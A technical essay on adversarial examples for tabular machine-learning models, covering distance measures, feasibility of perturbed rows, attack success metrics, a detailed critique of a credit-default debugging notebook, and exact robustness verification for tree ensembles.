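# Adversarial examples in tabular machine learning: single rows that flip predictions and what they reveal about a model

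## What counts as an adversarial row, and how instability is measured

An adversarial example is an input, found or built by deliberate search, on which a machine learning model gives a wrong or unreasonable output. Researchers first studied such inputs in image recognition, where a pixel change too faint to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Tabular machine learning works on tables of data, such as bank records, medical measurements or network traffic logs. Lenders, hospitals and security teams use it to decide on loans, assess patients and flag fraud. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies that introduce or apply attacks on tabular models. They credit the first warning about such attacks to Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*.

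### Rows, scores and models

A row is one record in a table and might describe a loan applicant, a payment or a network connection. Its entries are the features, such as income, age or type of employment. A classifier turns the feature values into a score, often a probability, and a decision threshold turns the score into a class. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose estimated probability of default is 0.30 or more. If an applicant's score moves from 0.29 to 0.31, the predicted class changes. This is a flip, even though the swing, or change in score, is only 0.02. Another applicant's score may swing from 0.35 to 0.90 without a flip, so the usual attack statistics, which count only flips, would not include it.

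How a score changes when a row changes depends on the kind of model. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or XGBoost, adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree compares features with fixed cut points, so the score stays flat until a value crosses one, then jumps. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums, and its score mostly changes gradually. Its gradient, the slope of the model's error with respect to each feature, shows how to change a row to increase that error. Tree ensembles have no such gradient, so *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) left XGBoost out of its gradient attacks despite XGBoost's strong record on tables. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, is a pretrained network that predicts new rows from labelled rows supplied at prediction time, so its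 prediction for an unchanged row can change when the labelled rows do.

### Two definitions

The security definition starts from a real row, the prototype row, which the model classifies correctly. An adversarial row is then a slightly changed version which the model gets wrong. Write x for the prototype row, y for its true class, f for the model and δ for the perturbation, the difference between the two rows. The changed row is x′ = x + δ, and it must satisfy

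f(x) = y, f(x′) ≠ y, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the size of the change and ε is the attacker's budget. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent payment that a model stops at 100 euros and lets through at 101. In credit the attacker is an applicant who wants an undeserved loan. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, model that case on German Credit, a public table of 1,000 loan applicants of whom 300 carry the label "bad".

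*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to search for an adversarial row. A bounded attack fixes ε and makes the model's error as large as it can within that limit. An unbounded attack looks for the smallest δ that produces a wrong prediction, so the size of δ estimates how far the row was from the decision boundary.

Model debugging covers a broader range of rows. *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models* (Hall and Burt, 2019) describes a systematic search for rows that evoke "strange or striking responses". These rows don't have to stay within a perturbation budget or resemble a real row, and nobody has to profit from the error. In one example from the article, a credit default model gave strikingly high probabilities of default when the two most recent card payments were low. Hall and Burt also recommend random attacks, in which the tester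 floods the model with random data to expose software and mathematical bugs.

Rows that meet the security definition can be counted, but only by assuming that y is still the right answer after the change. The debugging definition needs no label, but someone has to judge what is strange, and reviewers may disagree. It can also turn up rows that no one will ever submit. Whether an odd score on such a row matters depends on what the surrounding system lets through. For example, a model that approves a loan for an applicant with a negative income is harmful only if the application form accepts negative incomes. The term "adversarial row" can cover both definitions if it means a row, found or built by search, whose data do not justify the model's prediction.

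### How far is a small change?

Researchers mostly use three distances to measure how much a row has changed. L0 is the number of features that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change in any single feature. Researchers usually rescale the features first so that income in euros doesn't dominate age in years. *TabAttackBench*, by He and colleagues, maps every numerical feature to the range 0 to 1, using that feature's minimum and maximum.

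In a 2024 study, He and colleagues print several rows from Diabetes, a dataset of 768 patients with eight numerical features. A logistic regression model correctly classified one patient as not having diabetes, but predicted diabetes after the Carlini and Wagner attack, an unbounded method that favours small changes, altered the patient's row. The table shows the six features they print. The ranges are those of the public dataset, and the last column divides each change by its range.

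| Feature | Original | After attack | Range | Scaled change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 86 | 135.98 | 0–199 | 0.251 |
| Blood pressure | 68 | 63.93 | 0–122 | 0.033 |
| Skin thickness | 28 | 29.18 | 0–99 | 0.012 |
| Insulin | 71 | 69.29 | 0–846 | 0.002 |
| Body mass index | 30.20 | 43.22 | 0–67.1 | 0.194 |
| Age | 24 | 24.32 | 21–81 | 0.005 |

On these six features L0 is 6, L∞ is 0.25 and L2 is √0.102, or about 0.32. Nearly all of the L2 distance comes from glucose and body mass index. Two other attacks flipped the same patient's prediction with larger L2 distances. By the same calculation, L2 is about 0.49 for DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and about 0.85 for LowProFool, the method of Ballet and colleagues.

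The scaled figure of 0.32 sounds modest, but a quarter of the glucose range is the difference between 86 and 136, and at constant height the new body mass index means a patient who weighs 43% more. The ranges for glucose and body mass index also start at zero, a value no living patient has for either, and this extra width makes every change look smaller. The three distances also ignore how features move together. Somebody who gained that much weight would normally have much thicker skin folds, yet skin thickness rose by only 4%. He and colleagues therefore add the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features, so that a change against the usual pattern counts for more.

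A distance has little meaning unless the reader knows how the features were scaled and encoded. Many studies replace a categorical feature with one-hot columns, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. Switching an applicant from employed to unemployed changes one feature in the original table, so L0 is 1. In the encoded table, two columns change by 1 each, so L0 is 2, L∞ is 1 and L2 is √2, or about 1.41. That L2 distance is more than four times the one in the diabetes case, even though only one feature changed.

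Ballet and colleagues instead defined a tabular adversarial example by imperceptibility to an expert. Their method, LowProFool, penalizes changes to each feature in proportion to its correlation with the outcome, on the sensible theory that experts look hardest at the features that matter most. It can still make changes an expert would notice. On the diabetes patient above, LowProFool raised the two features with the most weight in the model, glucose and body mass index, to the top of their ranges, at 199 and 67.1.

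### Rows that could exist

A small change may still produce an impossible row. A feasible row is one that could occur in the world the table describes. Dyrmishi and colleagues sort the requirements for feasibility into three groups.

Some features are held fixed in the search for adversarial rows. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) attacked models trained on German Credit without changing age, credit history, personal status and sex, or other debtors or guarantors, because they assumed an applicant cannot directly modify them. Which features to fix depends on the purpose of the test. An auditor checking a model for discrimination may change only sex or race, and a flipped prediction would then be evidence of discrimination.

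An adversarial row must also respect each column's type and range. Age is a whole number, a yes/no field holds 0 or 1, and a category must be one of those on the form. German Credit contains only 33 different loan durations in months, according to *Adversarial training approach for local data debiasing* (2019), so an attack that treats duration as continuous will usually produce a value that no applicant in the table has, such as 27.4 months. Rounding fixes the type but can undo the flip. Some studies simplify the table to avoid this problem. Erdemir and colleagues dropped the categorical features that have no natural order and treated the remaining 12 features as continuous, which makes the attack easier to compute but the resulting rows harder to interpret as loan applications.

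The last group consists of relations between features. In one of Dyrmishi and colleagues' examples, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. A lender may also cap the loan at some share of income. An attack that edits features one by one easily breaks such rules.

He et al. (2024) give an example from COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants with predictions of reoffending. The original row describes an 80-year-old Caucasian man with no prior offences. The DeepFool attack changes his age to 18, his number of priors to 38 and his race to Native American, but leaves his age category as "Greater than 45". The attack counts as a success because it moves the model's prediction from "Medium-Low" to "High" risk, even though the altered row contradicts itself.

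On Adult, a census table used to predict income, DeepFool changed race in 9.95% of 6,513 attacked rows, sex in 5.3% and marital status in 16.83% when the target was a neural network. The other three attacks that He and colleagues ran on that table never changed these features. They attribute this to the attacks' failure to switch between one-hot encoded categories, not to any rule protecting the features.

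### When a flip is the right answer

Even when a changed row is feasible, the new prediction may be correct. Dyrmishi and colleagues consider a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. The row is possible and only one feature has changed, but the applicant is now a worse risk. A refusal may well be correct, and a model that did not respond to the change would be flawed.

The same doubt applies to the diabetes row. A patient with a glucose reading of 136 and a body mass index of 43 has a higher risk of diabetes than one with readings of 86 and 30. The formal definition keeps the original label y and counts any other prediction as an error, so a sensible response to a changed patient counts as a successful attack. This rarely causes trouble with images, since faint noise does not turn a cat into a dog. With tables, I would not assume that the original label still holds.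 A careful auditor first checks whether the perturbation changed the facts that the prediction depends on.

The same kind of search also produces counterfactual explanations, which show a refused applicant what would have to differ for the decision to change, such as a smaller loan or a shorter term. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020) uses an attack method to produce such explanations for credit models. In one of its German Credit examples, all three alternatives keep the applicant's age at 22, which makes them more useful as advice because applicants can't change their age.

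A counterfactual is useful when the applicant can really make the change and the new decision would then be right, whereas an attack succeeds when the decision changes and should not have. The same row can be either one. If an applicant pays off a credit card and reapplies, approval may be well founded. If the applicant leaves the card off the form instead, the model receives the same values and gives the same score, but the approval is a mistake. An audit therefore has to check how the values came about, not just the row itself.

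### What the attacker can see

How hard it is to find an adversarial row depends heavily on what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and parameters, and often its training data, and can compute gradients directly. *TabAttackBench* (He et al.) uses this setting because it gives an upper bound on vulnerability. A grey-box attacker has only some of this information, such as the training data but not the parameters.

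A black-box attacker can only submit rows and observe the output, and a score is much more useful to them than a decision. If the predicted probability of default falls from 0.45 to 0.41, the attacker learns that the last edit helped, even though the application would still be refused. If the system returns only "refused" both times, they learn almost nothing and must search for the point where the decision changes. Attackers can avoid many of these queries by training a surrogate model to imitate the target, attacking the surrogate, and submitting the resulting rows to the real system. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that query limits and detection systems restrict what an outsider can try.

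An organisation testing its own model has white-box access, so it can use gradients to find flips. A flip found this way is good evidence about the model, but weaker evidence that an applicant who receives a single yes-or-no decision could have found it.

### Counting the successes

Attack success rate is the share of attacked rows that the model misclassifies after the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of rows that the model still classifies correctly under attack. If both shares refer to the same rows, they sum to one, since every prediction is either right or wrong. Dyrmishi and colleagues state that the sum holds if and only if the attack starts from correctly classified rows, but their formulas divide both counts by the same total, so that condition is unnecessary.

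Attack success rate and robust accuracy may not sum to 100% when they are calculated over different rows. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test rows correctly, and an attack on those 800 flips 200. The success rate is 200/800, or 25%, while robust accuracy over the whole test set is 600/1,000, or 60%. They sum to 85%. The 200 rows that the model had already misclassified account for a gap of 20 points, but dividing the flips by 800 instead of 1,000 raises the success rate by 5 points, which leaves a gap of 15. With clean accuracy A and success rate s on the correctly classified rows, robust accuracy over all rows is A × (1 − s), provided that the rows already wrong stay wrong.

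An attack's success rate can depend heavily on which rows are counted. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer lending, reports that an undefended model's accuracy fell from 0.826 on clean rows to 0.795 under DeepFool. On the assumption above, the attack flipped about 3.8% of the correct predictions. But the share of good borrowers classified correctly stayed at 0.843, while the share of defaulters classified correctly fell from 0.758 to 0.602. The success rate among defaulters the model had classified correctly is therefore about 21%, which is the relevant figure for a lender worried about undeserved loans.

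In two-class problems, success rates can also mislead when they are measured against the true label. He and colleagues (2024) count an attack as successful if the prediction after it differs from the true label, whether or not the model was right beforehand. Against logistic regression, the fast gradient sign method, a one-step gradient attack, had success rates of 84.95% on Adult, 80.7% on German Credit and 79.3% on COMPAS, close to the model's clean accuracies of 85.3%, 80.5% and 79.6%. An attack that flips every prediction would produce this match, because it turns right answers into wrong ones and wrong answers into right ones, so its measured success equals the clean accuracy. These success rates therefore probably mean that the attack flipped almost every prediction.

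A success rate also needs a baseline. A random-noise control changes rows at random within the attack's limits, which helps distinguish the effect of a directed attack from the model's general fragility. *TabAttackBench* reports a success rate of 65.9% for Gaussian noise in its best case. Some of those successes may have been errors that existed before the noise was added, because the success formula counts all wrong predictions and the benchmark's weakest model misclassified 36% of its clean rows.

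## A row search on a credit default model, step by step

Patrick Hall (2019), who co-wrote the debugging article discussed above, published the code for its credit example as a notebook, which combines code, output and commentary. The notebook shows a complete row search on public data, so readers can check each step. Some steps contain mistakes that other audits could easily repeat.

### The table and the model

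The table is *Default of Credit Card Clients* (Yeh, 2009). It describes 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan in 2005, 22% of whom defaulted in the month after the records end. Its 23 features are the credit limit, sex, education, marital status, age, and six months of repayment statuses, bills and payments. All amounts are in Taiwan dollars. PAY_0 is the repayment status for September, the latest month, and PAY_3 is the status for July. PAY_AMT1 and PAY_AMT2 are the amounts paid in September and August.

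On the official scale, a status of −1 means the customer paid duly, and 1 to 9 count the months of delay. The table also contains −2 and 0, which the scale does not define. In a later course notebook on the same data, Hall (2020) labels −2 "no consumption" and 0 "use of revolving credit", meaning the customer carries a balance from month to month.

Hall trained XGBoost on 20,946 rows and kept 9,054 for testing. He also imposed monotonic constraints, which let the score move in only one direction as a feature rises and the others stay fixed. He took each direction from the sign of the feature's correlation with default, so the score can't fall when repayment status worsens or rise when a payment gets larger. The constraints are equally strict even where the correlation is tiny, as with age (0.014, against 0.325 for PAY_0).

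The model had an AUC of 0.78 on the test rows, meaning a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter 78% of the time. Hall used the same rows to decide when to stop adding trees, so this figure is probably slightly too high.

### Average curves and individual curves

One way to see how a score depends on a feature is to take a real row, change only that feature, and record the score at each new value. The result is the row's individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The average of these curves over all rows is the partial dependence curve. If f is the model, v the value given to the feature and rᵢ the rest of row i, then

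ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ) and PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ).

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced ICE plots because the average shown in a partial dependence curve can hide differences between rows. If a feature raises the score for half the customers and lowers it equally for the rest, the curve is flat.

Hall calculated both kinds of curve for PAY_0. He also calculated the log loss, a measure of error equal to −ln(p) for a customer who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for one who did not, where p is the score.

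| PAY_0 set to | Average score | Log loss, non-defaulters | Log loss, defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.165 | 0.160 | 1.582 |
| −2 | 0.165 | 0.160 | 1.582 |
| −1 | 0.175 | 0.172 | 1.523 |
| 0 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 1.520 |
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.280 | 1.136 |
| 2 | 0.557 | 0.809 | 0.484 |
| 3 | 0.557 | 0.809 | 0.484 |
| 10 | 0.557 | 0.809 | 0.484 |

The average score more than doubles between a delay of one month and a delay of two, then stays flat. The table doesn't establish Hall's conclusion that the model over-emphasises PAY_0, which rests on the large error for non-defaulters once their status is 2 or worse. The calculation changes the status but keeps the recorded outcome, so it assumes that people who paid would still have paid if they had been two months behind. Any feature that raises scores will increase the loss for non-defaulters and reduce it for defaulters, as happens here. A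 better test would compare the model's scores with the actual default rate among customers whose status really was 2. Hall does mention that above status 3 there are about as many payers as defaulters, which is not far from an average score of 0.557.

Few real customers have a status above 2, as Hall points out, so the flat part of the curve is weak evidence that a long delay is no worse than a two-month one. Hall gave every test customer a September delay of ten months, including those with no delay in August. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, warns that partial dependence relies on such predictions far outside the training data, and proposes accumulated local effects plots, which avoid this. Above 2, the trees simply repeat the score at 2. Hall finds this reasonable but suggests that staff could review new customers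 with longer delays.

### Why a blank scores like the best status

A missing PAY_0 gives the same average score as −2, to six decimal places. The two scores also match for each of the 11 customers whose ICE curves Hall calculated. He asks why a missing value should look better than a bill paid on time. The reason is probably the software.

Every split in an XGBoost tree has a default direction for missing values. According to the XGBoost paper, as quoted in the forum thread *How does XGBoost handle missing data?*, the software learns this direction from missing values in the training data. Hall's table has none. In pmarini's thread *xgboost handling of missing values for split candidate search*, T. Scharf trained a model on complete data and found that every split sent missing values down the branch for values below the cut point. A commenter there cites a remark that contradicts this rule,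 but Hall's figures fit Scharf's result. If every split treats a missing value as below its cut point, the model can't distinguish it from the lowest value in the column.

H2O's tree models instead send such blanks in the direction that most training rows took, according to *Missing Values*, a page of the H2O documentation. Fewer than a quarter of customers have a status of −2, so under that rule a blank would often have taken a different branch from −2 at the cut between −2 and −1.

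A lender whose data feed dropped PAY_0 would therefore give late payers much better scores, even without an attacker. Those scores come from a software default that nobody overrode, and nothing in the training data justifies them.

### The search from row 18421

The 11 ICE curves are for the test customers with the lowest and highest scores and the nine at the deciles in between. Hall started his search from customer 18421, at the 90th percentile, because her score moved most as PAY_0 changed. She is a single 24-year-old woman with a credit limit of 40,000. Her September bill was 19,012, and she paid 1,326 that month. Her repayment status was 0 for five months and then 2. The model gave her a default probability of 0.595, and she did default.

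Hall varied PAY_0, PAY_3, PAY_AMT1 and PAY_AMT2, which he chose by their Shapley values. These values divide a prediction into contributions from each feature. For each of the four features, the code takes ten evenly spaced values from 10% below the lowest value in the test rows to 10% above the highest. All combinations make 10,000 rows, with her other 19 features unchanged. The table compares some of these rows with her original row and with the point on her ICE curve where PAY_0 is −2.

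| Row | PAY_0 | PAY_3 | PAY_AMT1 | PAY_AMT2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 1,326 | 1,355 | 0.595 |
| Only PAY_0 changed | −2 | 0 | 1,326 | 1,355 | 0.151 |
| Lowest on the grid | −2.2 | −2.2 | 634,199 | 735,360 | 0.027 |
| Tied for lowest | −2.2 | −2.2 | 528,499 | 147,072 | 0.027 |
| Highest on the grid | 6.27 | 8.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.609 |

Nearly all the changes in score are downwards. Hall suggests that someone could use the highest-scoring rows to get another customer refused, but here those rows score only 0.014 above the starting row. A fair test of that attack would start from a customer with a low score.

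PAY_0 alone accounts for 0.444 (78%) of the 0.568 drop to the lowest score. When she and the other customers all have a status of −2, her score falls between the 50th and 60th percentiles, so apart from her September status she looks like an ordinary customer. Her sensitivity to PAY_0 is not exceptional either, since moving it from −2 to 2 adds an average of 0.39 across all the test rows.

Hall could have found the two extremes with two predictions instead of 10,000. Under the monotonic constraints, the lowest score must occur where both statuses are lowest and both payments are highest, and the highest score at the opposite corner. Other rows can tie with these two, but none can have a more extreme score. The rest of the grid is useful only for mapping the scores in between. The constraints also require the scores to be monotonic, so Hall's finding that they stayed monotonic in every test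 mainly confirms that XGBoost applied the constraints correctly.

The maps are easy to misread. One of them, the source of Hall and Burt's example about two low card payments, plots the highest score for each pair of payments over all values of PAY_0 and PAY_3. Its peak at two zero payments therefore comes from a customer who is also several months late. The map can't show how low payments would affect the score of someone with a good repayment record, so it doesn't support Hall's claim in the notebook that low payments alone can produce high scores.

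### Could these rows exist?

The lowest-scoring row describes a customer who pays about 634,000 in a month, with a credit limit of 40,000 and an August bill of about 20,000. Real statuses are whole numbers, so a status of −2.2 doesn't exist. Neither do the other nine on the grid, which go up from there in steps of 1.21 (−0.99, 0.22, 1.43 and so on).

The invalid codes are easy to repair. A tree's cut points lie between values that occur in training, so −2.2 should fall on the same side of every cut as −2, and replacing it with −2 should leave the score unchanged. The payments are a more serious problem. Three-quarters of the customers in the table paid 5,006 or less in September, but the grid jumps from zero to about 105,700 for that month and from zero to 147,072 for August, so it skips the range where most payments lie. Only 100 of the 10,000 rows have zero for both payments, and the other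 9,900 each contain a payment more than twice this customer's credit limit.

Overpayment is possible, and the table's negative bills suggest that some customers were in credit. But Hall calls the combination of a long delay and a huge payment unrealistic, since a customer who has paid in more than the limit has nothing left to default on. He still counts the model's response to such rows as a fault, a "non-robust" interaction between features. It is at least as likely that the model learned nothing about these customers and extended the scores of the nearest real ones. A simple input check could reject such rows before the model scores them.

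Rules about feasible rows can also be too strict. A reviewer might reasonably require that a delay grow by no more than one month at a time. That rule would reject the prototype row, whose status goes from 0 in August to 2 in September. The first row of the table makes a similar jump, from −1 in July to 2 in August. An auditor should test such a rule on the original data before using it to discard search results.

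### An attack, or a customer who paid on time?

Changing only PAY_0 avoids most of these problems. If −2 does mean "no consumption", it is a slightly awkward code for a woman who owes 19,012 and is making payments, although the table contains real customers with that code and large bills. A status of 0 fits her better, since she had it in each of the previous five months with similar bills, and nothing in the resulting row looks impossible. Hall's printed figures for her stop at −0.5, where she scores 0.163. The average curve is nearly flat between −0.5 and 0, so she would probably score about the same at 0.

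The lower score would be right if the bank recorded a 0 because she had kept up her payments, and wrong if somebody altered the record after she fell behind. Hall describes an attack of the second kind, using hacked or falsified application information. But repayment status comes from the bank's own ledger, not a form the cardholder fills in, so an attacker would need access to the bank's data or an easy way to reset the status without becoming any more able to pay.

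Even if the score should fall, it may fall too far. The size of the drop is justified if customers like her default about 16% of the time at status 0 and about 60% at status 2. The search can't show whether they do, because it produces only scores for altered rows, not outcomes.

For customer 18421, the status change flips the prediction at any decision threshold between about 0.17 and 0.59. Hall doesn't set a threshold in this notebook, but in a companion notebook, *Part 2* (2019), chooses the one with the best F1, which balances the share of predicted defaulters who really default against the share of all defaulters that the model finds.

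### The residual and demographic searches

Hall then repeated the search from a customer with a relatively large residual, or prediction error, to see which changes would reduce it. He chose customer 6898, at the 80th percentile of log loss, who had scored 0.584 and did default. The error was modest, with a log loss of 0.537, compared with 0.693 for a score of 0.5. It ranked high only because most customers don't default and have small losses.

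The search also nearly repeats the earlier one. The label stays at "defaulted", so the loss is −ln(p), and the rows with the smallest loss are those with the highest score. Hall reports that the results basically confirm his earlier findings, as expected.

We learn more by sorting real customers by their residuals, which requires no search. Hall did this in the 2020 notebook with a different tree model. One customer owed 150 dollars in each of six months and was recorded as up to seven months late. The model gave her a default probability of 0.886, but she didn't default. Another customer with almost the same row scored 0.867 and didn't default either. The model's predictions seem to depend strongly on the length of the delay even when the debt is trivial. Two customers are weak evidence, though, since even a good model will be badly wrong about a few of the 8,940 in the validation set. Hall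 added a feature, the standard deviation of a customer's six bills, and reports that the retrained model improved.

The demographic search in the 2019 notebook varies age, education, sex and marital status. Hall introduces its prototype as a relatively young married man with a graduate education, but the row he prints, number 7411, describes a married man of 52 with a university education. The code prints this customer, who is at the 70th percentile of the score, but starts the search from the customer at the 80th, number 6219.

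Hall finds that education has little effect and that older, male and married customers get higher scores. His constraints had already fixed the directions of the age, sex and marital status effects. He had constrained the score to rise with age and to fall as the codes for sex and marital status rise, and men have a lower code than women, as married customers do than single ones. The search could therefore measure only the size of these effects, for one customer, and he describes them as small compared with those of other important features. The grid's 10,000 rows cover at most 560 different cases, because its ten values for sex amount to two distinct codes, and there are only four codes for marital status, seven for education and ten ages.

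Hall notes that US credit models would not normally include these features and that he kept them only as an example. He recommends a proper disparate impact analysis, which compares outcomes between groups of real people.

### A million random rows on one line

For the random attack, Hall generated a million rows, drawing each feature uniformly from a range that extended a third beyond its minimum and maximum. He scored the rows once as they were and once with some values removed at random.

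The code resets the random seed to 12345 before it fills each column, so every column receives the same sequence of random numbers, scaled to its own range. The first row lies 93% of the way along all 23 ranges. It describes a customer aged 93.7 with a credit limit of 1.24 million, payments of around a million in several months, and a delay of 9.7 months in all six months. Without missing values, all million rows lie on a straight line in 23-dimensional space, so no row combines a long delay with small payments, or a young customer with a high limit.

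The printed rows roughly show how the score changes along the line. It is 0.304 near the bottom end, falls to 0.003 about 16% of the way up, rises to 0.44 at 32%, and is about 0.50 at both 57% and 93%. A few hundred evenly spaced rows would have given almost the same curve. Setting the seed once, before the loop over the columns, would have made the columns independent and kept the test reproducible.

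Rows with values removed no longer fall on the line. The plot's legend gives the share of missing data as 33%, but the code removes 15%; 33% is how far the random values may exceed the observed range. Hall notes that missing values raise some scores and lower others, and treats this as a pattern to investigate. The software default described above would explain it. The default treats a missing repayment status as the best one, which lowers the score. It treats a missing credit limit, bill or payment as the smallest value, which raises the score because Hall constrained it to fall as those features rise. The rows with extreme scores fit this explanation. The row with the lowest score, 0.001, is missing all six statuses. The row with the highest, 0.994, has delays of 9.6 months and is missing its credit limit, five of its six bills and two of its six payments.

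Hall also concludes that an attacker could now make the model output nearly any probability. The test shows that the model returns confident scores for absurd customers, but a basic input check would reject these rows, which contain fractional codes for sex and ages up to almost 100.

### Hall's remedies

Hall suggests several repairs. A developer could edit the finished model to weaken its dependence on PAY_0, or retrain it with stronger regularisation, which penalises complicated or extreme fits. Deleting some values during training could also make the model rely less on any one feature. He also proposes assertions, rules that run when the model scores a row and can flag it, override its prediction or send it to a person. He recommends monitoring for known adversarial rows and detecting others with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal rows and reconstructs unusual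 ones poorly.

Hall's suggestion to use assertions that replace suspect values with missing ones at scoring time would backfire here. The model scores a blank PAY_0 the same as −2, so an assertion that blanked the field for customer 18421 would cut her score from 0.595 to 0.151. The developer would first have to retrain the model on data with missing values so that it learns a sensible direction for them at each split.

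Assertions that reject rows are safer. A rule could send an application to a reviewer if PAY_0 is blank or not a whole number on the scale, or if a payment exceeds the credit limit. Every low-scoring row that Hall prints from the grid would fail both checks. The row with PAY_0 changed to 0 would pass, as it should, because an honest customer could have the same values. Checking a single row can't reveal a falsified status, but comparing it with the bank's payment ledger might.

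A monitor would have to flag whole regions of inputs, such as very large payments combined with long delays. Flagging only exact copies of the search results would achieve little, since no real customer will pay 634,198.752 dollars with a status of −2.2. Hall doesn't test any of the repairs in this notebook by rerunning the searches, so their effect on this model is unknown.

### From one customer to a validation test

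With one plausible row, an audit like Hall's can prove that a single field can move a score by more than 0.4, and with one blank cell it can expose the missing-value default. It can't show how common such rows are, because the main grid search started from one customer out of 9,054, who was chosen for the sensitivity of her score.

Masoud Hashemi and Ali Fathi, of Borealis AI and the Royal Bank of Canada, proposed a broader test in *PermuteAttack*. They argue that adversarial rows belong in the ordinary validation of credit models, even if no one intends an attack, because such rows reveal where a model performs badly. For each test row, their method makes copies and replaces some of their values with others from the same column of the training data. It favours the copies whose scores moved furthest with the fewest and smallest changes, mixes their features, makes further random replacements,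 and stops when the model's predicted class for a copy changes.

Hashemi and Fathi tested a random forest of ten trees on German Credit, using 600 rows for training and 400 for the search. The method flipped all 400 predictions, changing an average of 2.35 of the 20 features per row. They describe this as accuracy falling to zero, but that would be true only if the forest had made no errors, since flipping a wrong prediction corrects it. When they barred the search from changing the three most important features, the average rose to 3.7.

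Some of the flips deserve a validator's attention. One applicant's default probability rose from 0.13 to 0.59 when the purpose of the loan changed from domestic appliances to a new car and the property entry changed from savings or life insurance to unknown. The loan amount, the term and the applicant's age stayed the same. A credit officer could judge whether those two changes justify the increase. In another test, the search could change only age, foreign-worker status, and the field that combines sex with marital status, and it flipped 105 of the 400 predictions (26%). Hashemi and Fathi treat this result as a sign of possible discrimination that needs further study. The test is a much broader check than a grid around one customer.

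Taking values from the training data rules out a status of −2.2, but it can still pair a huge payment with a small credit limit. Hashemi and Fathi therefore added Gibbs sampling, which redraws the changed features one at a time from real rows that are similar in their other features. To test this, they trained a second model to distinguish real rows from generated ones. It misclassified 12% of the generated rows as real without Gibbs sampling and 49% with it. The improvement is large, but the figures cover only the generated rows, and a detector that labelled rows by coin toss would also miss about half of them.

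Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest change. Hall's grid skips the values between its points, and the genetic search stops at its first success. The average of 2.35 features is therefore an upper limit, and some of the 400 predictions may flip with fewer changes.

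## Exact analysis of tree models: the smallest change that flips a row

Hall's grid and PermuteAttack can find a change that flips a prediction, but they can't rule out a smaller one. An exact search can do this for a tree ensemble because the ensemble's score takes only a finite number of values, and each value applies to a region with straight edges.

### Boxes and jumps

Each split in a tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the path to a leaf, the end point that holds an output value, limits each feature to a range. Together these ranges form a box, and every row in the box reaches that leaf. In an ensemble, each row reaches one leaf per tree. Rows that reach the same leaf in every tree fill a smaller box, where those leaves' boxes overlap. The total score is constant inside this smaller box and can jump at its edges.

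Take a model with two features, x1 and x2, and three trees with one split each. Two trees split x1, at 0.50 and 0.52, and one splits x2, at 0.30. Each tree outputs +1 if its feature is above the threshold and −1 otherwise, and the model predicts the positive class when the total is above zero. Three trees with two leaves each have eight combinations of leaves. Two of these are impossible, since x1 can't be at most 0.50 and above 0.52 at once. VoTE, the verifier in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), discards such combinations before it checks the rest. Six boxes remain, with these scores:

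| | x2 ≤ 0.30 | x2 > 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0.50 | −3 | −1 |
| 0.50 < x1 ≤ 0.52 | −1 | +1 |
| x1 > 0.52 | +1 | +3 |

The row (0.49, 0.35) scores −1. Raising x1 by just over 0.01 moves the row past the edge at 0.50 and changes its score to +1. No smaller change flips the score, because no other edge lies within 0.01 of the row.

A gradient attack would fail here because the slope is zero everywhere inside a box. An exact search measures the distance from the row to each box with a positive score. In L∞, which measures the largest change in any one feature, the three distances are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, so the smallest is 0.01. There is strictly no smallest change that flips the row, because x1 = 0.50 still gives −1 and every value above it gives +1, so researchers report the limit, 0.01.

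### A single tree

For one tree, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, give an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. It walks down from the root and narrows one feature's range at each split. At every leaf that predicts a different class, it works out how far the row lies outside the leaf's range for each feature. This gap is zero if the value is already inside the range. The largest gap is the L∞ distance to the leaf, and the smallest of these distances over all such leaves is the answer:

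r* = min over leaves i with another class of ( max over features t of gap(xₜ, range of t in leaf i) ).

Suppose a leaf requires glucose above 0.60 and body mass index above 0.45, on scales from 0 to 1, and a patient has 0.55 and 0.47. Glucose is 0.05 below its threshold and body mass index is already above its own, so this leaf is 0.05 away.

### Why many trees are harder

Whether an ensemble's prediction flips depends on the sum of its trees' outputs, so a search has to consider combinations of leaves. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that finding a row with a positive score is NP-complete, even with no limit on its distance from the original row. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

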